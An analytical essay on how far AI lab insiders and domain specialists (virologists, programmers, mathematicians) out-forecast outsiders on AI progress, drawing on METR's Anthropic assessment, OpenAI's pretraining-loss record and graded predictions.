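A chip analyst can estimate how much compute OpenAI will have next year, but can't see how much of it will go into training or whether the training will work. OpenAI's researchers know much more about both, but that doesn't necessarily make them good forecasters. Someone who has spent a month using a model due out next spring may know no more than anyone else about what AI will do in 2029. They may also own shares in the company, which could bias their predictions.

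### What staff see first

Staff at frontier labs can use a model for weeks or months before its release. They also see its scores rise or stall during training and know which methods the company plans to try next. In 2026 Anthropic let METR examine much of this material. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list, which includes results from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute used for each, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts of how a future model would perform. The "RSI" in the title stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.

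Failed training runs are especially hard for outsiders to learn about, because companies rarely announce them. In late 2024, news reports said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all having trouble with their next models. *Is AI progress slowing down?*, published that December by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, considered several explanations. The larger training runs might have failed for technical reasons, or they might have produced models too similar to GPT-4 to be worth releasing. Outsiders couldn't tell which, and the two explanations lead to different forecasts. Engineers might fix a technical fault within months, but a disappointing model suggests that building larger ones no longer helps much.

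Staff also know about new methods early, as OpenAI's did with reasoning models in the summer of 2024.

The companies' own use of AI gives staff another advantage. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices. Across the research organisation, AI agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. Before June, their total running time had been less than the human total. Few customers spend that much, so staff learn what the models can do under conditions that outsiders can rarely reproduce.

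However, an OpenAI researcher doesn't see Anthropic's training results, and a forecast of the best score by any AI system depends on every company.

### How long the lead lasts

The dates in the table come from four cases. Most of the leads are minimums, because staff usually knew before the date shown.

| What staff knew | Known inside by | Visible outside by | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| What GPT-4 could do | December 2022 | March 2023 | Over 3 months |
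| What Anthropic's Mythos-class models could do | April 2026 | June 2026 | About 2 months |
| What OpenAI's mathematics model could do | 6 October 2026 | November 2026 or later | At least 1 month |
| That OpenAI's pretraining had sped up | February 2026 or soon after | 22 November 2026 | Up to 9 months |

The GPT-4 date follows from a remark by Narayanan and colleagues that the model had finished training more than two years before they wrote. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026. It launched a model of the same class for general use on 9 June, according to its announcement *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

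The mathematics model is harder to date. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three of them the next day over an error. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong commenter gw guesses from the labels on an OpenAI chart that one major mathematical result came from GPT-6.2 Astra or from an internal model with the same pretraining. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. If it also wrote the manuscripts, the public could use it one to two months after they appeared. If an internal model wrote them, the public may still not have access to it. In either case, OpenAI's staff knew earlier what the model could do, since it had worked through about 4,000 problems before October.

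The lead can also be measured in capability. METR's report on Anthropic includes a chart of the company's models, some of them unreleased. dprkay (2026) points out in *dprkay's Shortform* that two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones and score 1.6 to 1.7 points higher on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. At the chart's recent rate of 29 points a year, that is about three weeks of progress.

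Three weeks can matter because progress is uneven. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that going from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview added 2.86 doublings to METR's time horizon, which would raise the horizon from about 12 hours to 87. METR later gave an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours for Mythos Preview, so 87 was probably too high. Still, staff who had tried the model before April knew about a large jump that outsiders could not have found in any published score.

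### OpenAI's pretraining record

The nine-month lead in the table concerns pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. Developers measure it after pretraining and before later stages such as reasoning training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). If it gives "chocolate" a probability of p, its loss on that token is −ln p. The loss on a whole text is the average over all N tokens:

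loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

This is the log score with its sign reversed, applied to words instead of events. Researchers also call it log-perplexity.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist reports the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on code from its internal codebase. The code is a good test because it isn't public, so a model can't have memorised it from the internet. An OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on an earlier discussion, called it "still the best thing" for this purpose.

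According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began to produce major results in mathematics. The typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model assigned to the correct next token is e to the power of minus the loss, so it rose from about 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

METR fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. The loss would take a little over three years to fall from 0.76 to 0.69 at the old rate and about five months at the new one.

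The new rate may not last. Gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the fast fall is mostly catch-up, and a forecaster who extends it for several years will expect far too much. The losses of older models fit this explanation. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's staff can probably tell how much of the fall came from catching up, but outsiders can't work it out from the published losses.

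Part of the break could also come from the measurement. After GPT-4, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, the change could have raised the later models' loss and hidden some of their progress before 2026. Mowshowitz doubts that the acceleration is an artefact, but OpenAI acknowledges that the test uses only a small amount of text.

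Even an accurate loss record leaves out much of what makes models useful. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A forecaster who knew only the loss would have missed that gain. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that among open-weight models with the same loss, capability still rose about half as fast as it did for the best open models overall, with an interval of 35% to 75%. It's unclear whether the same is true of closed frontier models.

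Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), says that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but excludes the effects of reinforcement learning. Staff who see results from both stages can combine them.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much faster Anthropic is improving its models, and how much of the speed-up comes from AI. The most useful public summary is Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

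METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, improvement was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave multiples between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up.

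Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was protecting information that could help competitors. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts. Readers can therefore learn METR's conclusion but have to trust its judgement on what caused the speed-up and what might stop it, which are the two points that matter most for next year.

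Outsiders have proposed other causes. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) observes that OpenAI's progress on the public Epoch index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025. Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year later. If so, its models should keep improving at the new rate, whereas the rate may keep rising as the models improve if the main cause is AI's contribution to research. METR probably saw evidence that would help decide between these explanations, but Cotra notes that METR's reasons for the 80% figure are redacted.

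Another challenge concerns the compute that Anthropic uses for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of research:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling the rate of progress would take about 3.5 times as much labour if labour alone increased, but only twice as much if research compute also doubled. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more compute, and that counting this extra compute reduces AI's share of the speed-up to below half. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, but this does not rule out a contribution from compute used for experiments.

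Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, reaches a much larger estimate of AI's effect on individual researchers. If compute and better methods each contributed half of past progress, doubling the pace of overall progress without faster growth in compute would require methods to improve three times as fast. If labour and research compute matter equally in finding those methods, labour would have to become nine times as productive. Cotra puts this multiplier at 4 to 9, then raises the estimate to about 10 because new ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff report a multiplier of about 12.

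The agreement with the staff figure is weaker support than it looks. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey gave little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people answer such questions badly.

Even with the redactions, the assessment changed some outsiders' forecasts. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026) concluded that AI was already much better at AI research than he had realised. He also thought the result ruled out the strongest claims that a compute shortage would prevent any such speed-up, though a shortage could still slow progress later. These people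 follow AI closely, so the private data must have contained something they could not easily work out from public sources.

### The case against deferring to insiders

Narayanan and colleagues argued in 2024 that people should stop deferring to insiders about the future of AI. They estimated that insiders were "at most a few months" ahead, because many companies were close to the state of the art and some released their models openly, and they considered that lead minor for a three-year forecast. They also thought people overestimated how much companies knew about safety, because whistleblowers had mostly relied on the same speculation as everyone else.

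They didn't think technical expertise helped much either. Academia also has plenty of it, and most AI forecasts are crude trend extrapolations that require little of it. Progress also depends on customers, money and public tolerance, which engineers tend to overlook. The essay cites a decade of overoptimism about driverless cars as an example. In LEAP, industry respondents made forecasts similar to those of economists, although few of the industry respondents worked at frontier labs.

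The last argument is about motives. Ilya Sutskever had reason to promote ever larger models while OpenAI was raising money. By late 2024 he was running a smaller company, Safe Superintelligence, which had to persuade investors that it could compete with much less capital, and he was saying that the age of scaling was over. The essay suggests that his message may have changed because his interests did. A speaker's interests are a reason to look for other evidence, and in this case OpenAI's loss record eventually supported him, since it shows that the company's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

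The essay's own forecast was better still. It said it was too early to declare scaling dead, because nobody outside the companies knew whether they had tried the obvious new ideas and failed. It also predicted rapid short-term gains from letting models reason for longer. Both claims turned out to be right, and the essay relied only on public information.

A lead matters less in a longer forecast. If capability doubles every four months, a four-month lead is one of three doublings in a one-year forecast and one of nine in a three-year forecast. The table adds some uncertainty by assuming that an outsider expects a doubling time of three to six months, and that an insider has the same uncertainty but already knows that capability will double in the first four months.

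| Forecast | Outsider's range | Insider's range | Reduction in uncertainty, in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 2× to 4× | 2.5× to 3.2× | Two-thirds |
| One year | 4× to 16× | 5× to 13× | One-third |
| Three years | 64× to 4,096× | 81× to 3,251× | One-ninth |

Narayanan and colleagues are therefore right about three-year forecasts if insiders know only the next few months' results, but they are wrong about six-month forecasts, because insiders have already seen most of what outsiders are trying to predict.

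An insider can also learn that the trend itself has changed. Suppose staff discover that the doubling time has fallen from four months to three and will stay there. Over one year, capability will double four times instead of three, so an outsider who assumes the old rate will forecast too low by a factor of 2. Over three years, it will double twelve times instead of nine, and the forecast will be too low by a factor of 8. This knowledge is more valuable at longer horizons, but only if the new rate lasts. OpenAI's staff were in roughly this position in 2026, when they could see the loss falling faster, but gw's catch-up explanation is a good reason to doubt that they knew how long it would continue.

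### "90 percent of the code"

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known near-term prediction by the head of a lab. He said in March 2025 that in three to six months "AI is writing 90 percent of the code", which put the later deadline in September 2025. He gave no probability and didn't specify whose code he meant.

jessicata, who collects and grades AI predictions each year on LessWrong, judged the forecast false in the relevant sense. Commenters on the post disagreed about what that sense was. One thought the number of lines was a natural reading, and another replied that anybody can write a script that produces endless lines. The context was jobs, which suggests that Amodei meant economically useful code. The table grades four readings.

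| Whose code | By September 2025 | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| All useful code worldwide | Wrong | About 18% of public pull requests showed signs of an AI agent in December 2026 |
| Code merged at large technology companies | Almost certainly wrong | AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code by October 2026 |
| Code merged at Anthropic | Probably wrong | Probably around 90% by spring 2026 |
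| Every line generated, including throwaway scripts | Impossible to settle | Nobody counts them |

Amplifying's figure of 18% is probably too low, but it is so far below 90% that the prediction, if it meant worldwide, was very likely still wrong more than a year after its deadline.

The Anthropic figure is inferred from the company's report that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If engineers still wrote as much code themselves as in 2024, Claude wrote seven-eighths of the total, or 88%. Anthropic says its engineers now mostly direct and review Claude's work, so Claude's share was probably higher. On the reading most favourable to Amodei, he was right about the direction and up to nine months late.

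A three-to-six-month forecast that is nine months late has missed badly in the near term. But someone planning for the next several years would have been much better off believing Amodei than assuming that programmers would keep typing most of their code.

The share of code AI writes is also a poor measure of how much it helps. Anthropic says the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR's Kwa (2026) calculated that the increase implies researchers are at least twice as productive, assuming the code is as good and as concise as before, but some of his colleagues disagree. Programmers' measured speed has sometimes differed sharply from how fast they believed they were.

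### Other dated predictions

The table includes every prediction about AI capabilities in jessicata's 2025 collection that was due by the end of 2026 and was made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft or xAI, or by the person in charge of one of those companies or its AI work. It omits Amodei's, which appears above. A few famous failures would be weak evidence about lab leaders in general, because people remember bold predictions.

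| Forecaster | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI (2024) | AI probably smarter than any single human in 2025 | Miss |
| Elon Musk, xAI (2025) | AI smarter than any human at anything by the end of 2026 | Very likely a miss |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta (2025) | AI writes most of the code for certain Meta projects within 12 to 18 months | Plausible, but depends on Meta's own figures |
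| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft (2025) | AI that can act over "infinitely long time horizons" by the end of 2026 | Very likely a miss |
| OpenAI (2025) | AI capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 | Hit, but far too cautious |

Musk's second prediction has a few weeks left to come true. In autumn 2026, METR found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, so some people were still better at that work. Suleyman's prediction fails for a similar reason. OpenAI reports that a person had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully.

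OpenAI, by contrast, underestimated AI progress. It expected very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 or later. By the end of November, its model had solved or advanced hundreds of mathematical problems, and Anthropic's Claude had helped Levent Alpöge prove the Riemann hypothesis. An outsider who assumed that labs always exaggerate would have lowered OpenAI's forecast and made it less accurate.

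Five predictions are too few to measure anyone's skill, and the collection is selective. Jessicata notes that most of the predictions about 2025 overestimated AI, but also that people who make notable near-term predictions tend to expect impressive AI.

In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI also set itself the goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026. It says that, by its own measurements, it has met the goal. Its definition requires the system to carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system can meet this definition even if people have to intervene often. A company can move money and people towards a target, so meeting one is evidence of good planning as well as good forecasting. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

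Lab researchers sometimes make more precise forecasts than lab leaders. In 2025 Julian Schrittwieser of Anthropic predicted that models would be able to work autonomously for eight hours by mid-2026. Whether he was right depends on how reliable the model has to be. In May 2026 METR put Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more for a 50% success rate, but only about three hours for 80%. An outsider could have made the same forecast by extrapolating from GPT-5's horizon in August 2025, which gives about 6 hours by mid-2026 with METR's seven-month doubling time and 14 with a four-month one.

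### Private knowledge, sincere forecasts and public statements

People with inside information also disagree. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company attributed the unusually high score of a new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the lab, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

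Both statements could be true. The October report was about how fast capability rose, while the November article was about how often Google released models. If a company releases models twice as often but each improves on the last by half as much, capability rises at the same rate as before. AI's contribution may also have grown in the weeks between the two statements. But someone who heard only the first would have had a very different idea of the company's position from someone who heard only the second.

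Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how a public statement can leave out useful private knowledge. Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public sentence may well have been true, but many readers would have taken it to mean a factor of about 1.5.

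A factor of 2 mattered because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the policy's early warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing quoted by Cotra that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Companies have a reason to exaggerate progress when they want investment, and a reason to understate it when they approach a limit in their own safety policies. Outsiders therefore can't correct for bias by lowering every estimate from a lab.

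Some disclosures deserve more trust because they can hurt the company that makes them. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's loss record would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. The numbers are also specific enough that later results could contradict them. In the same post, he wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. Forecasters can't score that statement because of the word "conceivably," even though Pachocki has seen the unpublished data.

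Insiders probably show their sincere expectations most clearly in the forecasts they make for their own planning, such as the predictions for a future model that Anthropic showed METR. Researchers use these forecasts to decide what to train, so errors hurt their own work and impressing investors gains them little. The public can't see or score them. If companies published the forecasts a year later alongside the results, competitors would learn much less than they would from current ones, and outsiders could measure how well insiders predict their own models.

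## Specialists in the fields that AI is entering

Virologists, programmers and mathematicians know the work that AI models are beginning to do, which complements lab staff's knowledge of the models. A forecaster can reasonably ask a mathematician, for example, when AI will prove hard theorems. Specialists in all three fields have now made predictions that can be compared with results. Most of these predictions were far off, with some underestimating AI's abilities and others overestimating them.

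### Biologists

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity, and 22 superforecasters, how AI might change the risk of an epidemic. One question was when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on a written test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Virologists with internet access average about 22% on the test's questions in their own specialities.

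Most participants expected AI to reach this level only after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. The specialists and the superforecasters expected about the same wait, so knowing biology gave no apparent advantage. But in the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' forecasts were at least better than the superforecasters' on all four AI tests.

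Biologists made the opposite mistake about how much AI would help people in a laboratory. In 2025 the nonprofit Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 beginners spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks, some with only the internet and others with AI models as well. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters beforehand what share of each group would complete three core tasks.

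| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were furthest off, mainly because they overestimated how many beginners would succeed without AI. They expected 30%, more than four times the actual share, and seem to have underestimated how hard their own work is for a beginner. The gap between their medians with and without AI, a rough measure of how much they expected AI to help, was 10 points, compared with 8 for the superforecasters. The superforecasters still expected a larger proportional gain, since they thought AI would double the success rate and the virologists thought it would raise the rate by a third.

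The ranking of the groups is uncertain because there were only 17 virologists, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The trial's result is also based on very few successes, about five people without AI and four with it. By a rough calculation, four successes in a group of that size are compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%. AI may therefore have helped somewhat, but even the superforecasters' 16% was probably too high.

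After learning the result, the forecasters expected that in a repeat of the trial, only 7% of an AI-assisted group would succeed with 2026's models, and 11% with 2030's. They may have overcorrected, given how few people finished and how fast the models have improved.

The specialists underestimated a capability and overestimated its effect. These errors are compatible, because a model can write better answers than a team of virologists and still be little use to a beginner who has to carry out the work by hand.

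### Programmers

Programmers can watch AI work on their own tasks every day, which might make them good judges of it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) tested this for METR in a randomised trial with 16 developers. They all worked on large open-source projects and had an average of five years' experience on them.

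Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on each one. The developers completed 246 tasks. AI was allowed on 136 of them, and for those they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The team also offered 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts, some of them from frontier labs, money for accurate predictions of the result. The table converts all the answers into the time needed with AI for a task that takes 100 minutes without it.

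| | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

AI made the developers 19% slower, with an interval from 2% to 39%. Their forecasts were closer than those of either group of outside experts, but they had still expected AI to make them faster, and doing the tasks hardly changed their minds.

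The developers could predict fairly well which tasks would take longer, but not how AI would affect those times. Their forecasts for each task had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when AI was allowed and 0.59 when it was not. Screen recordings suggest some of the reasons for AI's effect. With AI, developers spent less time writing code and more time writing prompts, waiting and checking the output, and they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

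The slowdown may not apply to other programmers. It was larger on tasks the developers knew well, and a newcomer to a small project might have gained a lot from the same tools. METR (2025) suspected that "AI slows down developers" might not be true in general, and considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust lesson.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI appeared to cut completion times by 18% for the ten developers who had returned from the first trial (interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new recruits (interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group.

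METR thinks these figures are probably too low, because many developers no longer want to work without AI. Some declined to take part, though METR's pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour may also have been a reason. Between 30% and 50% of participants withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

A study can underestimate how much time AI saves if developers withhold tasks on which AI helps. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for 30 of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI saves 15% of the time over all 100 tasks, but if she withholds 20 of the 30 on which it helps, it saves only about 6% over the remaining 80. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* adjusted the experiment's data for missing tasks and developers, using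 assumptions that deliberately favoured AI, and estimated a speed-up of about 20%.

Programmers' own estimates are much higher. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. METR's staff, who knew about the first trial, gave the lowest answers of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who had reported gains of tenfold or more. It could inspect the work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

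This evidence is mostly about how well people judge existing tools. A programmer who misjudges how much AI helps her today could still correctly predict next year's benchmark scores, and the trials don't test such predictions. But the trials are a reason for caution about forecasts of uplift, because those can start from a wrong estimate of today's uplift, as the forecast in *AI 2027* apparently did.

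The survey also asked for one forecast. On one version of the question, the median respondent estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and expected it to multiply that value by 2.5 in March 2027. Growth at the same rate would bring the multiplier to about 3.1, so respondents expected growth to slow. METR hopes to survey the same people again, but that would only compare their forecast with a later self-report.

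### Mathematicians and FrontierMath

More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems in FrontierMath, which Epoch AI released in late 2024. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2% of them. Terence Tao and Timothy Gowers, both Fields Medalists, looked at some of the research-level problems. Second Thoughts' *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back* quotes Tao as calling them "extremely challenging". Tao thought that in the near term, solving them without an expert in the area would take something like a graduate student in a related field, working with AI and algebra software. Gowers had no idea how to solve the ones he saw. According to Wolf (2025), Tao predicted that such problems would "resist AIs for several years".

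Many of their colleagues agreed. Yang-Hui He (2026), in *Calabi-Yau at 50*, recalls a feeling at the launch that the benchmark would be safe from AI for years and that scores would not pass 5%. Within months, scores were between 10% and 25%, and by the end of 2025 the best score was 40.7%.

Those scores include easier problems, so they don't by themselves refute Tao. Tier 4, a set of 50 harder problems that Epoch AI added in 2025, is the better test. *AI co-mathematician* (2026), which presents a system of AI agents for mathematical research, quotes Epoch AI's description of some of these problems as "potentially remaining unsolved by AI for decades". The table combines results from Yang-Hui He, Wolf and *AI co-mathematician*.

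| Date | Best score on Tier 4 |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | About zero |
| July 2025 | 6.3% |
| October 2025 | About 10% |
| May 2026 | 48% |
| Summer 2026 | About 90% |

The May 2026 system had no limit on how much text it could generate, so its score is not strictly comparable with the others. The early scores were also low partly because of how the problems were chosen. Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* describes a weekend in May 2025 when thirty mathematicians tried to write problems that OpenAI's o4-mini couldn't solve, earning $7,500 for each success. A test made this way starts with a low score for that model, and later models can improve on it quickly.

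Even so, the problems that Tao expected to last several years were meant to be easier than Tier 4, and in under two years AI could solve nearly all of Tier 4. Epoch AI's remark about decades could still be true of the few problems that remain, but it was a very poor guide to how long the benchmark would stay useful.

Epoch AI also interviewed the Fields medallists Tao, Gowers and Richard Borcherds, and the olympiad expert Evan Chen, at about the time of the launch. Borcherds guessed that AI would overtake people at mathematical research in about ten years. Tao thought it very unlikely that AI would do research unassisted within three to four years, and expected a long period of collaboration first. That period hasn't ended, and the Riemann proof was a collaboration. But AI working alone has since solved five of Epoch AI's open research problems, so Tao's forecast looks much less likely to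 hold than it did.

Borcherds did better on formalisation, which means translating proofs into code that a computer can check. He said AI was already close to formalising much of human mathematics, while Tao expected it to be useful for writing papers in around five years. Yang-Hui He reports that in September 2026 Claude formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. A team of experts had expected to spend years on it.

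### What is hard for people and what is hard for models

Tao's comment on FrontierMath shows why mathematicians expected its problems to remain hard for AI. Learning the background for one narrow field takes a person years, so a problem that requires it is out of reach for almost everyone else. A model has been trained on text from all of these fields. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* examined a model that had set a new record on FrontierMath, and described the improvement as one in short-answer problems that need deep background knowledge and precise calculation. Both are hard for people but comparatively easy for a model.

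The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted on downes.ca, called FrontierMath "Moravec's paradox in disguise". The roboticist Hans Moravec had observed that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and the reverse. The biologists' two errors fit this pattern too. AI did well on expert questions that most virologists get wrong, but it gave beginners little help with practical work.

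Tao also pointed out that a narrow research area may have only a dozen relevant papers, too few to train on, and that AI was bad at learning from a failed attempt. Both were reasonable observations about the models of 2024. But developers were already working on the second problem, and the reinforcement learning behind OpenAI's o1, which helps a model notice and fix its own mistakes, would soon reduce it. Epoch AI noted that none of the four interviewees, including Tao, had mentioned this method.

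Specialists may not know what current models can do. At the Berkeley weekend, the number theorist Ken Ono gave o4-mini a question he considered a good PhD-level problem. It spent two minutes on the related literature, tried a simpler version of the problem, and had a correct answer in about ten minutes. Ono said he had never seen that kind of reasoning in a model. Epoch AI had already found in April that the same model could solve about 20% of the original FrontierMath problems.

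AI developers expected faster progress than Tao did. In a 2024 interview excerpted in Math Scholar's *New AI stuns mathematicians with its problem-solving skill*, the interviewer told Tao that Tony Wu and Christian Szegedy of xAI expected machines to be better than any human at finding proofs in two to three years. Tao expected a useful "co-pilot" in three. By December 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) described AI as superhuman at solving open problems, which is much closer to Wu and Szegedy's forecast.

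Szegedy had made a cruder forecast in 2020. He reasoned that computers passed people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, so they should pass them at proving theorems by 2030. Yang-Hui He says that mathematicians took this as a joke because it relied on only two data points, and that it now looks too cautious. An extrapolation from two points deserves little trust even when it comes true, and Szegedy's success may be partly luck, but his forecast didn't depend on how hard people find proofs.

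Specialists can forecast well when they also follow AI development. Yang-Hui He had used machine learning in mathematics since 2017 and knew that experts on fluid equations were working with Google DeepMind. From January 2026 he told audiences to expect DeepMind to announce a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem by the end of the year. The announcement came in September, but from Anthropic and OpenAI. This is a single forecast, reported by the man who made it, but it drew on knowledge of both the mathematics and AI.

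### What specialists can judge

FrontierMath requires each answer to be a single number so that a computer can mark it. Mathematicians mostly write proofs, and only a mathematician can judge whether an AI system that does well on FrontierMath would also do well at writing proofs. In October 2026, First Proof (2026) gave five AI systems ten research problems, each known to have a proof of at most 12 pages. Thirty experts then met to grade the anonymised answers.

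The best system solved nine and GPT-6 Astra solved seven, which suggests that the high FrontierMath scores reflected real mathematical skill. The experts also found faults that checking only numerical answers would have missed. Only four of Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately, and a third of the best system's answers received negative average scores for their writing. To predict when AI will write publishable papers, a forecaster needs this information as well as the number of correct answers.

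Specialists are also needed to judge whether a result matters. In 2025 a team that included Tao and Javier Gómez-Serrano tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It improved on the best known solution to 23 of them and equalled it on 36. Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine (*The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, 2026) that an expert in the right area could probably have found any one of the results in a few months. The team got comparable results in a day or two in fields that were not its own. Someone who saw only the 23 improvements might have thought the system had done something mathematicians couldn't.

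Epoch AI now asks mathematicians to judge importance before AI attempts a problem. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection of open problems, nobody knows the answers in advance, and mathematicians have graded how much a solution would matter. Yang-Hui He gives the results as of autumn 2026:

| Grade | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | 22 | 6 |
| Solid result | 18 | 2 |
| Major advance | 6 | 1 |
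| Breakthrough | 3 | 1 |

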